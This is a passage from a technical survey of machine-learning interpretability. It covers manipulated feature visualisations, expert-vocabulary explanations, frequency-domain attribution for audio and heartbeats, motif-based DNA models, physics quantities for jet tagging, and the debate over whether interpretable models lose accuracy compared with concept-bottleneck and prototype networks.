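Feature visualisation generates a picture instead of choosing among photographs. It starts with noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient to make a neuron's activation as high as possible. The result is supposed to show what the neuron responds to, but in 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that it can mislead. They added small circuits to a network so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures they had chosen, while the network's behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed the same. This works because the process doesn't need to pass through realistic photographs, so a neuron can respond to one thing in photographs and to something else in the artificial images along the way.

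A dishonest supplier could use this trick to pass an audit. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks, which have no such circuits, also process visualisations very differently from photographs. They also proved that one can infer little about a neuron's behaviour on other inputs from its maximum activation without strong assumptions about the network.

### Starting from an agreed vocabulary

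One reply is to stop naming what the network contains and let experts fix the words. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, ask experts for concepts and for rules that combine them. A green metallic bee, for instance, has a green head and no fuzzy body. Their system, FLUENT, trains a separate predictor for each concept on a backbone's activations and measures how often each is wrong. It then gives every rule the score

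P(predicted label | rule's class) × Σ Π P(prediction | concept) P(concept)

where the sum covers all combinations of concepts that satisfy the rule, and the product covers the concepts it mentions. The rule with the highest score becomes the explanation, illustrated with highlighted patches and, for absent concepts, with pictures of other bees.

Suppose the classifier outputs "bumble bee", which it does for 90% of bumble bees and 10% of green bees. The concept predictors detect a green head and no fuzz. Each predictor is right 90% of the time, and each concept is present in half of all pictures. The rule for green bees scores 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.020, and the rule for bumble bees, fuzzy and not green, scores 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002. FLUENT would select the green bee rule with 90% confidence but leave the classifier's output unchanged, so the user would see the label "bumble bee" next to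 the rule for green bees.

The disagreement could warn a careful user, but it also shows that the rule isn't the reason for the classifier's decision. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. On bee photographs, the class implied by the rule was correct less often than the classifier's prediction for all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. In a synthetic test, two versions of one backbone both classified more than 94% of pictures correctly, but FLUENT found the right rule for 93.7% of pictures with one and 54.0% with the other, whose concept predictors were much weaker. Using a fixed vocabulary makes the meanings of the words clear, but it requires giving up the claim that they describe what the network found.

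## Text, sound, medical signals, DNA and particle collisions

FLUENT works only if experts can agree on words for what they see. For photographs, they usually have to draw up a list of these words themselves. Some other fields have had such a list for decades, because their raw measurements are about as hard to read as pixels.

| Data | One entry | Why it means little alone | What experts use instead |
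|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A word | Its effect depends on the words around it | Phrases and sentences |
| Sound, heartbeats, brain waves | The signal at one instant | It changes if the recording starts slightly later | Frequencies and named wave shapes |
| DNA | One of four letters | Each letter occurs everywhere | Motifs, short patterns that proteins bind to |
| Particle collisions | The momentum in one detector cell | The same decay scatters particles differently each time | Mass and other physical quantities |

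### Words in context

Individual features are more meaningful in text than in the other domains in this section. As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues recommend scoring systems only for tabular data, and networks that keep different kinds of information apart for text, images and time series. That seems too strict for text. A linear model with one weight per word is a long scorecard, and a doctor can audit parts of it. If a model that looks for pneumonia in X-ray reports gives points for "fever", she will probably approve, but she will object to points for the name of a hospital.

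The difficulty starts with a report that reads "The scan shows no pneumonia." Suppose a network gives these scores for pneumonia, depending on which of the last two words it receives:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "no" | 0 |
| "pneumonia" | 3 |
| "no pneumonia" | −1 |

If the words acted separately, the full phrase would score 0 + 3 = 3. It scores −1, so the remaining −4 comes from combining them. Shapley values have to divide this −4 between the two words. "Pneumonia" adds 3 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so it gets the average, 1. "No" adds 0 when it is added first and −4 when it is added second, so it gets −2. These values add up to the phrase's score of −1, but a map of them would mark "pneumonia" as evidence of pneumonia in a sentence that rules it out.

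A designer can make "no pneumonia" a feature with its own weight. This doesn't help with "no fracture, effusion or pneumonia", where other words separate "no" from "pneumonia". The number of possible pairs is also large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs. Longer units have a more definite meaning but are rarer. A whole sentence may occur only once in the data, which is not enough to fit a weight to it.

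Deleting a word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as deleting "no" does here, though it doesn't leave a black square the way masking part of an image can. A person can still read the altered sentence and judge whether the model's new answer is reasonable. Language models complicate this slightly by splitting rare words into pieces, so one input entry may be only part of "pneumonia".

### From instants to frequencies

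A sound file lists air pressure readings, often taken thousands of times per second. Each reading depends on where the wave is in its cycle, so starting the recording a moment later changes almost every reading, even though a listener hears the same tone. A map that marks important instants is therefore of little use for explaining a model that recognises tones.

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert a map of relevance over time into one over frequencies without retraining the model. Suppose a recording has four readings and is the sum of a slow sine wave and one twice as fast, and a linear model detects the slow wave.

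| | Instant 1 | Instant 2 | Instant 3 | Instant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fast wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Recording | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Model's weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Relevance (recording × weight) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model's output is 8, the sum of the last row. All of it comes from the slow wave, since multiplying each wave by the weights separately gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 for the slow wave and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for the fast one. The last row is misleading because it makes the first and last instants look three times as important as the middle ones. That difference comes entirely from the fast wave, which has no effect on the output.

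The general method puts two extra steps in front of the model. One converts the recording into frequencies and the other converts it straight back, so the model receives the same input and gives the same answer. An attribution method can then stop at the frequencies. If xₙ is the reading at instant n, Rₙ its relevance, and xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ the part of the reading that comes from frequency k, the relevance of that frequency is

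R₍ₖ₎ = Σₙ xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ × Rₙ / xₙ

Each reading is the sum of its parts, so the total relevance stays the same. For deep networks, Vielhaben and colleagues mostly take Rₙ from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output, layer by layer, and divides the relevance among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Integrated gradients would also work.

They tested this on a network that had to recognise which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 readings. On average, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80% when the signal was noisy. The figures for the plain gradient were 51% and 46%. The results were worse when they cut the signal into windows to show when each frequency mattered. With windows a tenth of the signal's length, only 36% of the positive relevance was in the right place, because a short window can't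 separate similar frequencies.

Someone who knows which frequencies matter for a task can check whether the model relies on them. A network that guessed a speaker's sex from short recordings relied mainly on 99 to 156 hertz for men and 182 to 255 hertz for women, along with some multiples of these pitches. These ranges are close to the published ones for male and female voices. In another test, Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every recording of the word "zero" before training a network to recognise digits. The network then answered "zero" for 98% of noisy recordings, whatever the digit. The map over frequencies showed relevance concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was. On the map over instants, the only visible sign that the network relied on the noise was some relevance in the silence before and after the word.

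Changing the unit can also change the conclusion. One network sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. A map of the relevance of each instant in a normal beat highlighted the sharp central spike that cardiologists also look at. When relevance was mapped over frequencies instead, much of it fell on frequency zero, the average level of the recording, which was the most relevant frequency for 44.3% of all test recordings. Both maps divide up the same total relevance, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong. Shifting each recording to an average of zero would show whether the network's answers depend on the average level.

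A frequency map has the same faults as the attributions used to compute it. It can also assign relevance to a frequency that the model uses only to cancel noise, as happens with linear weights on brain recordings.

A short burst in a brain recording is easier to describe with wavelets, brief waves that have both a position and a frequency, than with frequencies alone. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends virtual inspection layers to wavelets and compares them with two methods that hide parts of the signal. FreqRISE averages the model's outputs over thousands of random masks. XACT, which the paper introduces, learns a single mask that hides as much of the signal as possible while preserving the model's output.

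On artificial telephone tones, where two frequencies identify the key, the two highest-ranked entries were correct 97.0% of the time for XACT, 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for relevance propagation. On spoken digits and sleep recordings, no method was best on every measure. FreqRISE did best when Frehr and colleagues rebuilt the signal from the parts each method ranked highest, but its maps were nearly as spread out as possible. On sleep recordings rebuilt from FreqRISE's choices, the model's average confidence in the right answer rose to 95%, although the model is only 80% accurate on complete recordings. A method may therefore score well on this test by selecting parts that make an unusually clear example, rather than the parts that decided the original answer.

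### Motifs in DNA

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The proteins that switch genes on and off bind to motifs, short patterns in which some letters can vary. Biologists write a motif as a table with a score for each letter at each position. They search for the motif by sliding the table along the sequence and adding up the scores, which is also how the first layer of a convolutional network works.

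Suppose the motif is GATA, with +1 for each matching letter and −1 for any other. GATA scores 4 and GATC scores 2. An ordinary unit passes on these scores, so the near miss gets half the value of the full match. A unit that outputs exp(score) gives 54.6 and 7.4, so the full match stands out much more. This matters because ordinary networks often learn fragments of motifs in the first layer and assemble them in later layers. According to the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), first-layer filters learn motifs reliably only if the network's design strongly favors this.

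Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, use the exponential version in a network that resembles a scorecard. It consists of many separate units. Each has one filter, 19 letters long, followed by two small layers that turn the filter's matches into a single number. The prediction for a protein is

score = constant + Σ weight of unit × output of unit

After training, software compares each filter with a database of known motifs and names the filters that match. If a unit with the FOX protein family's motif outputs 2 and has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 points, and no later layer can change that.

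Novakovsky and colleagues first used ExplaiNN to predict which of 50 proteins bind to 200-letter stretches of DNA. Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 units. With that many, ExplaiNN did better than three ordinary convolutional networks and almost as well as DanQ, a more complex network. The 50 proteins have 33 distinct binding patterns, of which ExplaiNN's filters recovered 19 with 100 units and 21 with 300. Post hoc methods found about as many in DanQ.

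A unit's weight can be misleading unless it is multiplied by the unit's output. Some units with the motif of a protein called CTCF contributed almost nothing to the predictions for CTCF, although their weights for it were negative. Those weights alone would suggest that the motif counts against binding.

ExplaiNN's main limitation is that it cannot represent interactions between different motifs. Novakovsky and colleagues compared it with DeepSTARR, an ordinary deep network, on enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.61 for ExplaiNN and 0.68 for DeepSTARR on one type of enhancer, and 0.71 and 0.74 on the other. When they moved one motif closer to another in random sequences, DeepSTARR's prediction rose by more than the two motifs' separate effects, while ExplaiNN's did not. ExplaiNN could learn such an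 effect for two copies of the same motif, because one unit processes both. According to the genomics review, post hoc scores of single letters have the same limitation. They add up, so they cannot express a dependence between motifs, just as separate scores for "no" and "pneumonia" cannot express that one word negates the other.

Novakovsky and colleagues tested whether known motifs could replace learned ones by fixing a model's filters to motifs from the database and applying it to data from immune cells. Even with 1,492 of these filters, the model did much worse than one with 300 learned filters. When they let training adjust the database filters, accuracy recovered, but more than 35% of them no longer matched the motif they had started from, so their original names would have been wrong. One turned into the motif of a different protein that is important in those immune cells.

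Others convert DNA into a table before fitting any model. Bentley and van der Schaar (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, point out that sparse linear models and decision trees aren't designed to work on raw sequences. Their system describes sequences to these models by properties that biologists recognise, which traditionally include motifs and the frequencies of short strings of letters. A card could then include a line such as "contains GATA: +1". The seizure score also uses named patterns, which neurologists supply.

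### Physical quantities in place of a network

In a particle collider, a fast quark or gluon produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Physicists can record the jet as an image, such as a 32-by-32 grid with the momentum in each cell. A W boson, a heavy particle that decays into two quarks, tends to produce a jet with two dense cores, while most other jets have one. The position of any single particle is largely random.

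Physicists have therefore long summarised jets in quantities such as mass. To calculate another such quantity, they multiply two particles' shares of the jet's momentum by each other and by the angle between the particles, then add up the results over all pairs. Two particles with half the momentum each, at an angle of 0.4, give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If one has 90% of the momentum and the other 10%, the result is 0.036. The quantity is large when the momentum is spread over widely separated particles.

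Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, look for a few such quantities that could replace a convolutional network trained on the pictures. They need a measure of whether two models make the same decisions. Theirs takes every pair of one W jet and one ordinary jet, and counts how often both models put the pair in the same order. Suppose there are four jets:

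| Jet | Network's score | Physical quantity |
|---|---|---|
| W boson, first | 0.9 | 8 |
| W boson, second | 0.6 | 5 |
| Ordinary, first | 0.7 | 6 |
| Ordinary, second | 0.2 | 7 |

The network and the quantity order three of the four pairs the same way, so the agreement is 0.75. They order the second W jet and the second ordinary jet differently. Both order the second W jet and the first ordinary jet wrongly, but that pair still counts as an agreement because the aim is to reproduce the network's ordering, including its mistakes. An agreement of 0.5 would mean no relation between the two.

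The search starts with a small neural network that receives only the jet's mass and momentum. Faucett and colleagues collect the pairs of jets that it orders differently from the large network. From 7,545 candidate quantities, they choose the one that agrees best with the large network on those pairs. They add it to the small network's inputs, retrain the network and repeat. The table shows how often each model ranks the W jet higher and how closely it agrees with the large network.

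| Inputs | W jet ranked higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and five other established quantities | 95.04% | 0.971 |
| The same six and one found by the search | 95.28% | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven found by the search | 95.28% | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 candidates | 95.35% | 0.978 |
| The picture (large network) | 95.31% | 1 |

A small network using nine quantities is thus practically as accurate as the network that uses the picture. When Faucett and colleagues looked for quantities that corrected the small network's errors instead of its disagreements with the picture network, accuracy never exceeded 95.1%. Some W jets look just like ordinary ones, and a search guided by errors keeps concentrating on pairs of jets that nobody could order correctly.

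In the second row of the table, however, adding one more quantity closed the gap in accuracy but left the agreement almost unchanged, so two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on about 3% of pairs. The choice of that quantity was also somewhat arbitrary. It was a type that physicists had overlooked, which emphasises high-energy particles and departures from two cores, but counting the particles in the jet worked nearly as well, at 95.25%. The search therefore identifies quantities that can stand in for the network, but it doesn't establish that the network computes them. A small neural network still combines the nine inputs, so nobody can add up the result by hand.

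More recent work looks for the quantities inside the network. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise jets from top quarks, which decay into three quarks. Quantities that describe two cores were easier to predict from the network's activations than those that describe three. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network mainly recognises the W boson produced in the top quark's decay. This is plausible, but the network may not use these quantities even if they can be predicted from its activations.

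Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, test more directly whether a network uses such a quantity. They made 50,000 small changes to the particles in a jet and fitted a simpler model to the resulting changes in a transformer's output. They then used this model to rank pairs of particles by how strongly they acted together, and compared the ranking with each pair's contribution to the quantity in the example above. For jets with two cores, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for a transformer that receives information about pairs of particles, including their angles, and about zero for a plain transformer. But the best networks of the two types had similar accuracy on ten kinds of jet, at 82.8% and 81.9%.

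The zero is less certain than the 0.3 because the simpler model typically captured only about 85% of the variation in the plain transformer's output, compared with 99% for the first transformer. Still, a network can evidently classify jets well without relying much on the pairs that matter most to a standard physical quantity.

### Complete and incomplete vocabularies

Physicists can search thousands of candidates because a rule generates them from three choices: how many particles to combine, which angles to include and what powers to raise them to. If the basic family is extended without limit, it can express any jet quantity that does not change when a particle splits in two or emits a very faint one. In practice, the 486 candidates, together with mass and momentum, matched the network.

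The units must describe the input completely, and they must also mean something to the people who check the model, as pitch does for a voice. Software can convert a sound or a photograph into frequencies and back without loss, but a birdwatcher would have no use for a list of the frequencies in a photograph. Pixels also describe a photograph completely, but individual pixels mean little to people.

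Experts recognise some of the meaningful patterns in DNA, but far from all of them. The review *Decoding enhancer complexity with machine learning and high-throughput discovery* reports that up to half of the motifs that models learn match no known binding site. Some of these may be errors of the method, and others may have an unidentified biological role.

Ordinary photographs are harder to describe with meaningful features. Even the 112 attributes recorded for each bird photograph usually fail to identify the species, and there is no rule for generating the missing attributes. Some narrow kinds of image are easier, such as mammograms, because radiologists already had standard terms for the shape and margin of a mass.

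## Comparing accuracy and size with scoring models

A small network that received nine physical quantities ranked jets about as accurately as a network that received the whole picture. This result is easy to interpret because both networks did the same task on the same data, which is rarely true when scoring systems are compared with image classifiers. The recidivism card predicts one uncertain event from a few facts that clerks recorded, while a bird classifier chooses among 200 species using 150,528 brightness values. The card ranks a pair of prisoners correctly about 70% of the time, and a good bird classifier is right more than 80% of the time, but these figures mostly reflect how hard the two problems are.

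A fair comparison would use the same cases, the same task and similar effort in fitting each model. It would also define "interpretable" beforehand, since the definition matters a great deal in the long dispute over accuracy.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and isn't based on data. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that "there is no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff", at least over the whole process of preparing data, fitting models and revising both.

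Rudin's main example of that process is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret its models, it found and corrected problems in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. This is a good reason to start with a readable model, but it doesn't show that such a model will ultimately predict better than a black box, since one could also train a black box on the corrected data. It also helped that people could recognise errors in inputs such as inspections and cable records.

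Rudin also cites results on fixed datasets. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as the black boxes with explanations that the organisers had asked for.

A more thorough search during fitting can also make a model smaller and more accurate. Rudin and colleagues show two decision trees for a standard test problem. CART, an algorithm from 1984, produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69.4% of new cases. A modern algorithm that searches for the best tree produced one with 9 end points that was right on 73.2%. Someone who compared only the CART tree with a neural network might have blamed interpretability for a difference in accuracy that was partly due to a poor search.

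Other results suggest that interpretable models are slightly less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so risk can rise with age and then level off, for example. The black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0%. The paper concludes that its results count somewhat against Rudin but do not settle the matter. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two comparisons. In one, on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. The other, on policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

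*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that the trade-off is between interpretability and the specialist work needed to build the model. Rudin agrees that this work can be considerable, but thinks it is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions. The paper also quotes particle physicists who do expect a loss of performance when neural networks are involved. The jet quantities fit both views, since using the nine inputs lost almost no accuracy but depended on a family of formulas that physicists had already worked out.

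For tabular data, then, the loss of accuracy seems to be small and sometimes zero. This does not carry over directly to images, because Rudin and colleagues don't require an image classifier to be sparse. They accept that making a model sparser almost always reduces accuracy, particularly when the model is very small. But a network could meet their requirements for images without losing accuracy, even if every model as short as the recidivism card performed terribly.

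### Why a readable model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the best:

R = { f : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

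Here f* is the best model, or another reference model, and ε is the extra loss that the designer will tolerate.

Suppose a model predicts an arrest if a prisoner is younger than some cut-off age. The best cut-off is 27.3 years, but any cut-off between 23 and 33 makes at most one more mistake per hundred prisoners than the best one. The cut-offs 25 and 30 are then nearly as accurate and easier to remember. Any range at least five years wide contains a multiple of five, but a narrower range, such as 27.1 to 27.6, may contain none.

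Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr develop the general version in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), with complicated functions in place of ages and simple functions in place of round numbers. If the good complicated functions fill a large enough region, and every complicated function has a simple one close to it, then at least one simple function must be good. The paper measures the size of the region by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models considered that are good. If cut-offs could range from 18 to 68, the ratio in the example would be 10/50, or 20%. Extending the range to 118 would lower it to 10%, so the ratio depends partly on which models one chooses to consider.

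Measuring the set directly is usually hard, so Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. Different algorithms do perform similarly on recidivism data, but neural networks do far better than decision trees or linear models on photographs, at least when the algorithms receive pixels.

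### Noise and photographs

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the difference to noise. A problem is noisy if identical inputs can have different outcomes, as with two prisoners who have the same record. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models generalise worse. The designer then has to choose from a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family performs about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the last step with decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, where this share, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as the models became more complex.

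Rudin classifies computer vision as non-noisy, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She writes that extremely complex networks now dominate such problems, and that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent for them. That effect is her best general reason to expect an accurate, readable model, so this reason is weakest for ordinary photographs.

But noise depends on the question as well as the input. A clear photograph of a woodpecker more or less determines its species, but a mammogram doesn't determine whether a woman will have cancer in five years. The argument might therefore apply better to medical forecasts from images than to recognizing birds. It would still hold only if some family of simple models could approximate the complicated ones. Short formulas over pixels can't, and prototype networks might, but the theorem doesn't establish that they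 can.

For images, Rudin and colleagues argue for the claim in the opposite direction. They infer that the Rashomon set contains interpretable networks because some prototype and concept networks match the accuracy of unconstrained ones. This is reasonable if those networks do match that accuracy and are interpretable, but the case for images then depends on the experiments and gets little support from the theorem.

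### From existence to search

Rudin warns that a readable model may be hard to find even if one exists. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) write in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that the full set of good ProtoPNets is intractable to compute because it would involve every possible backbone and prototype. They fix the backbone and prototypes and search only the weights of the last layer.

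With everything else fixed, the loss has a single lowest point, w*, and near it the loss is roughly bowl-shaped:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. If there is just one weight, H is 0.04, and the designer will accept an increase of 0.02 in the loss, the weight can move by up to 1 from its best value. A prototype with a best weight of 0.8 can then have any weight from −0.2 to 1.8, which includes zero, so the designer can remove it, but one with a best weight of 1.5 has to stay. When there are many weights, the others can also shift to compensate for the one removed.

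The original ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, so its last layer has 400,000 weights and H has 160 billion entries. If each prototype can count only towards its own species, the layer has 2,000 weights and H has 4 million entries. With this restriction, Donnelly and colleagues could compute the set in less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone.

They tried the method on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories using 21 prototypes. Ten of the prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that every model in the set required the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

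The search made the model shorter without reducing its accuracy, as Rudin would predict. It also showed that the network depended on a prototype that appeared unrelated to the lesion. Every model in this set shares the same backbone, and changing the last layer cannot improve how the backbone recognises lesions.

### Image models beside their own backbones

Researchers usually test whether interpretability reduces accuracy by comparing a constrained network with an ordinary one on the same backbone. Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of its uninterpretable counterparts, with a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points. They matched some of the best networks of the time by combining several ProtoPNets, but a combination of three has three backbones and 30 prototypes per species, so it is more accurate than a single ProtoPNet partly because it is larger.

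Koh and colleagues make a similar claim in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately as a standard model, and did so even when trained on a quarter of the data. In identifying birds, the standard model was wrong 17.5% of the time, the jointly trained bottleneck model 19.9% and the independently trained one 24.0%. The independent version lost the most accuracy, and it is the closest to a scoring system because its last step learns from true concept labels.

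Some of a bottleneck's accuracy can also come from leakage. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 substantially lowered the accuracy of a plain bottleneck on the same birds.

Newer models have mostly closed the gap. Gong and colleagues' bottleneck was 0.3 points more accurate than the linear classifier they compared it with, and isolating the parts of the bird lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because an accuracy of about 85% on the 5,794 test photographs has a standard error of about half a point. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a small bottleneck to imitate an ordinary network. The bottleneck matched the network's accuracy on most of six datasets, exceeded it on one dataset of flowers, and came within two points of it on dogs and skin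 lesions.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports less favourable results for concept models. The standard model was the most accurate on every dataset, with both a ResNet-50 and a CLIP backbone. Its sparse version, which used only a few of the backbone's internal features, did poorly. The better concept models also used few terms, and their accuracy fell between the two. This suggests that sparsity caused much of the loss and that well-chosen concepts recovered part of it. The paper's own model was the most accurate concept model in most cases, but a second network computes its final weights, which adds another part that nobody can interpret.

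Matching the accuracy of its own backbone is also a lower standard for a network than the one the recidivism card meets. No method that anyone has tried on the prisoner data is much more accurate than the card. The early ProtoPNets were compared with backbones that were right on about 80% of bird photographs, while the unconstrained version of IsoPartFormer is right on 92.6%. "No loss of accuracy" therefore means no loss relative to a particular network, and a designer who needs the best available accuracy has to check whether the constraint also preserves the accuracy of the best available backbone.

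### Counting the terms

Size is easier to measure than interpretability, but it isn't obvious what to count. The recidivism card has five terms. A linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 species has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, and a ResNet-50 backbone beneath it has roughly 23.5 million. At one weight per second, reading the card would take five seconds, the linear layer more than six hours, and the backbone about nine months of continuous reading.

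This comparison is somewhat unfair to bird classifiers, because the card predicts only one thing. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 species, and distinguishing 200 takes at least eight. If each species had its own five-line card, there would be 1,000 lines in total, but a birdwatcher would only need to read the cards for the species she was considering. It therefore makes sense to count the terms in one decision as well as those in the whole model.

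The simplest remedy is to set most of the weights to zero. Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Madry introduced a fast way to do this for the last layer of a deep network in 2021. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses their software to minimise

classification loss + λ × [(1 − α) × ½‖W‖ + α × Σ|w|]

where W contains all the weights and ‖W‖ measures their overall size. With α at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty comes from the sum of absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The penalty is easier to optimise than RiskSLIM's count of terms, but it does not produce whole numbers. The paper chose λ so that each class kept between 25 and 35 weights. For 200 species, that is still 5,000 to 7,000 weights in total.

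*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* calls the average number of non-zero weights per class the number of effective concepts, or NEC. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that a fixed NEC restricts the model more when there are fewer classes. With an NEC of 5, a model for 200 species can use up to 1,000 different concepts, but a model for two diseases can use only 10. The paper proposes the number of contributing concepts, or NCC, which is based on how much each concept adds to a decision. In an invented example, six concepts with non-zero weights contribute to a species' score:

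| Concept | Weight | Concept score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long bill | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| White back | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Spotted wings | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Red crown | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Barred tail | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Crest | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This species counts as 6 towards the NEC, but the first three concepts supply 9 of the 10 points, so three are enough to cover 80% of the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a similar count for the directions in FaCT. Accuracy on ImageNet rose with the number of directions active in a picture, but far fewer directions were enough to cover 80% of the positive evidence for one class.

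A short list of this kind can leave out the terms that decided the answer. Suppose a second species also gets 9 points from the bill, back and wings, but only 0.4 from the rest. The first species wins by 10 to 9.4, and its whole lead comes from the three concepts the list omitted. Counting the terms needed to explain the lead over the runner-up would be more informative.

One can also count how many concepts a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over three datasets, nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts and was still reasonable at 50. *AnyBottle* needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy on three of its datasets. For a model that is right 80% of the time with all its concepts, that would mean being right 72% of the time.

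These counts don't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Random concepts can also preserve a backbone's accuracy, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that this takes about half as many concepts as the backbone has activations (about 1,000 for a ResNet-50) and works less well with a sparse last layer. If a model stays accurate with 30 concepts, those concepts are therefore probably useful directions, even if their names are wrong.

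### Checking a concept without following its extraction

All these measures cover only the concepts and leave out the millions of weights used to detect them. Rudin and colleagues accept this for images. They separate feature extraction from prediction, and argue that a person who cannot follow the extraction may still be able to see that it worked. A birdwatcher can confirm that a woodpecker has a long bill without knowing how the network detected it, then follow the sum that produces the prediction.

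Scoring systems also depend on steps that nobody inspects. The breast cancer card depends on a radiologist's judgement of shape and margin, and the recidivism card depends on arrest records that police and clerks produced. If an uninspected step made a model uninterpretable, few scoring systems would count as interpretable.

The reply is convincing about whether a concept is present, but it doesn't cover the evidence the network used to detect the concept. Someone who checks the bird's bill would not notice that the network had judged the bill's length from the tail, and the next bird with an unusual tail might then get the wrong score. A radiologist can make this kind of mistake too, but a colleague can ask her to point to the irregular edge, and she learned the term from people who apply it to the edge.

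Checking by eye works better for named concepts than for a prototype's similarity scores, but even concept scores can be ambiguous. A score of 0.6 for "long bill" could mean that the network is unsure or that the bird's bill is of medium length.

Using more concepts also makes errors more likely and harder to catch. If each concept score is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all five scores on a short card are right for 77% of pictures, but all 112 scores in a bird bottleneck are right for only 0.3%. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. A person can check five items on every case but will probably skip most of a list of 112.

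Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. By that standard, the recidivism card is fully interpretable once its inputs are given, while prototype and concept networks are partially interpretable. The difference is smaller, but still there, if one also counts the people who supply the card's inputs.

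### Clinical scores and deep networks

In medicine, readable models and deep networks sometimes exist for the same kind of data. Whether they are comparable depends on the task, the patients and the source of the inputs.

| Readable model | Deep network | Who supplies the readable model's inputs | Same task? | Same patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-RADS (thyroid) | Network by Buda and others | Radiologists | Yes | Yes |
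| 2HELPS2B (seizures) | ProtoPMed-EEG | Neurologists and medical records | No | No |
| AsymMirai (breast cancer) | Mirai | The early layers of Mirai | Yes | Yes |

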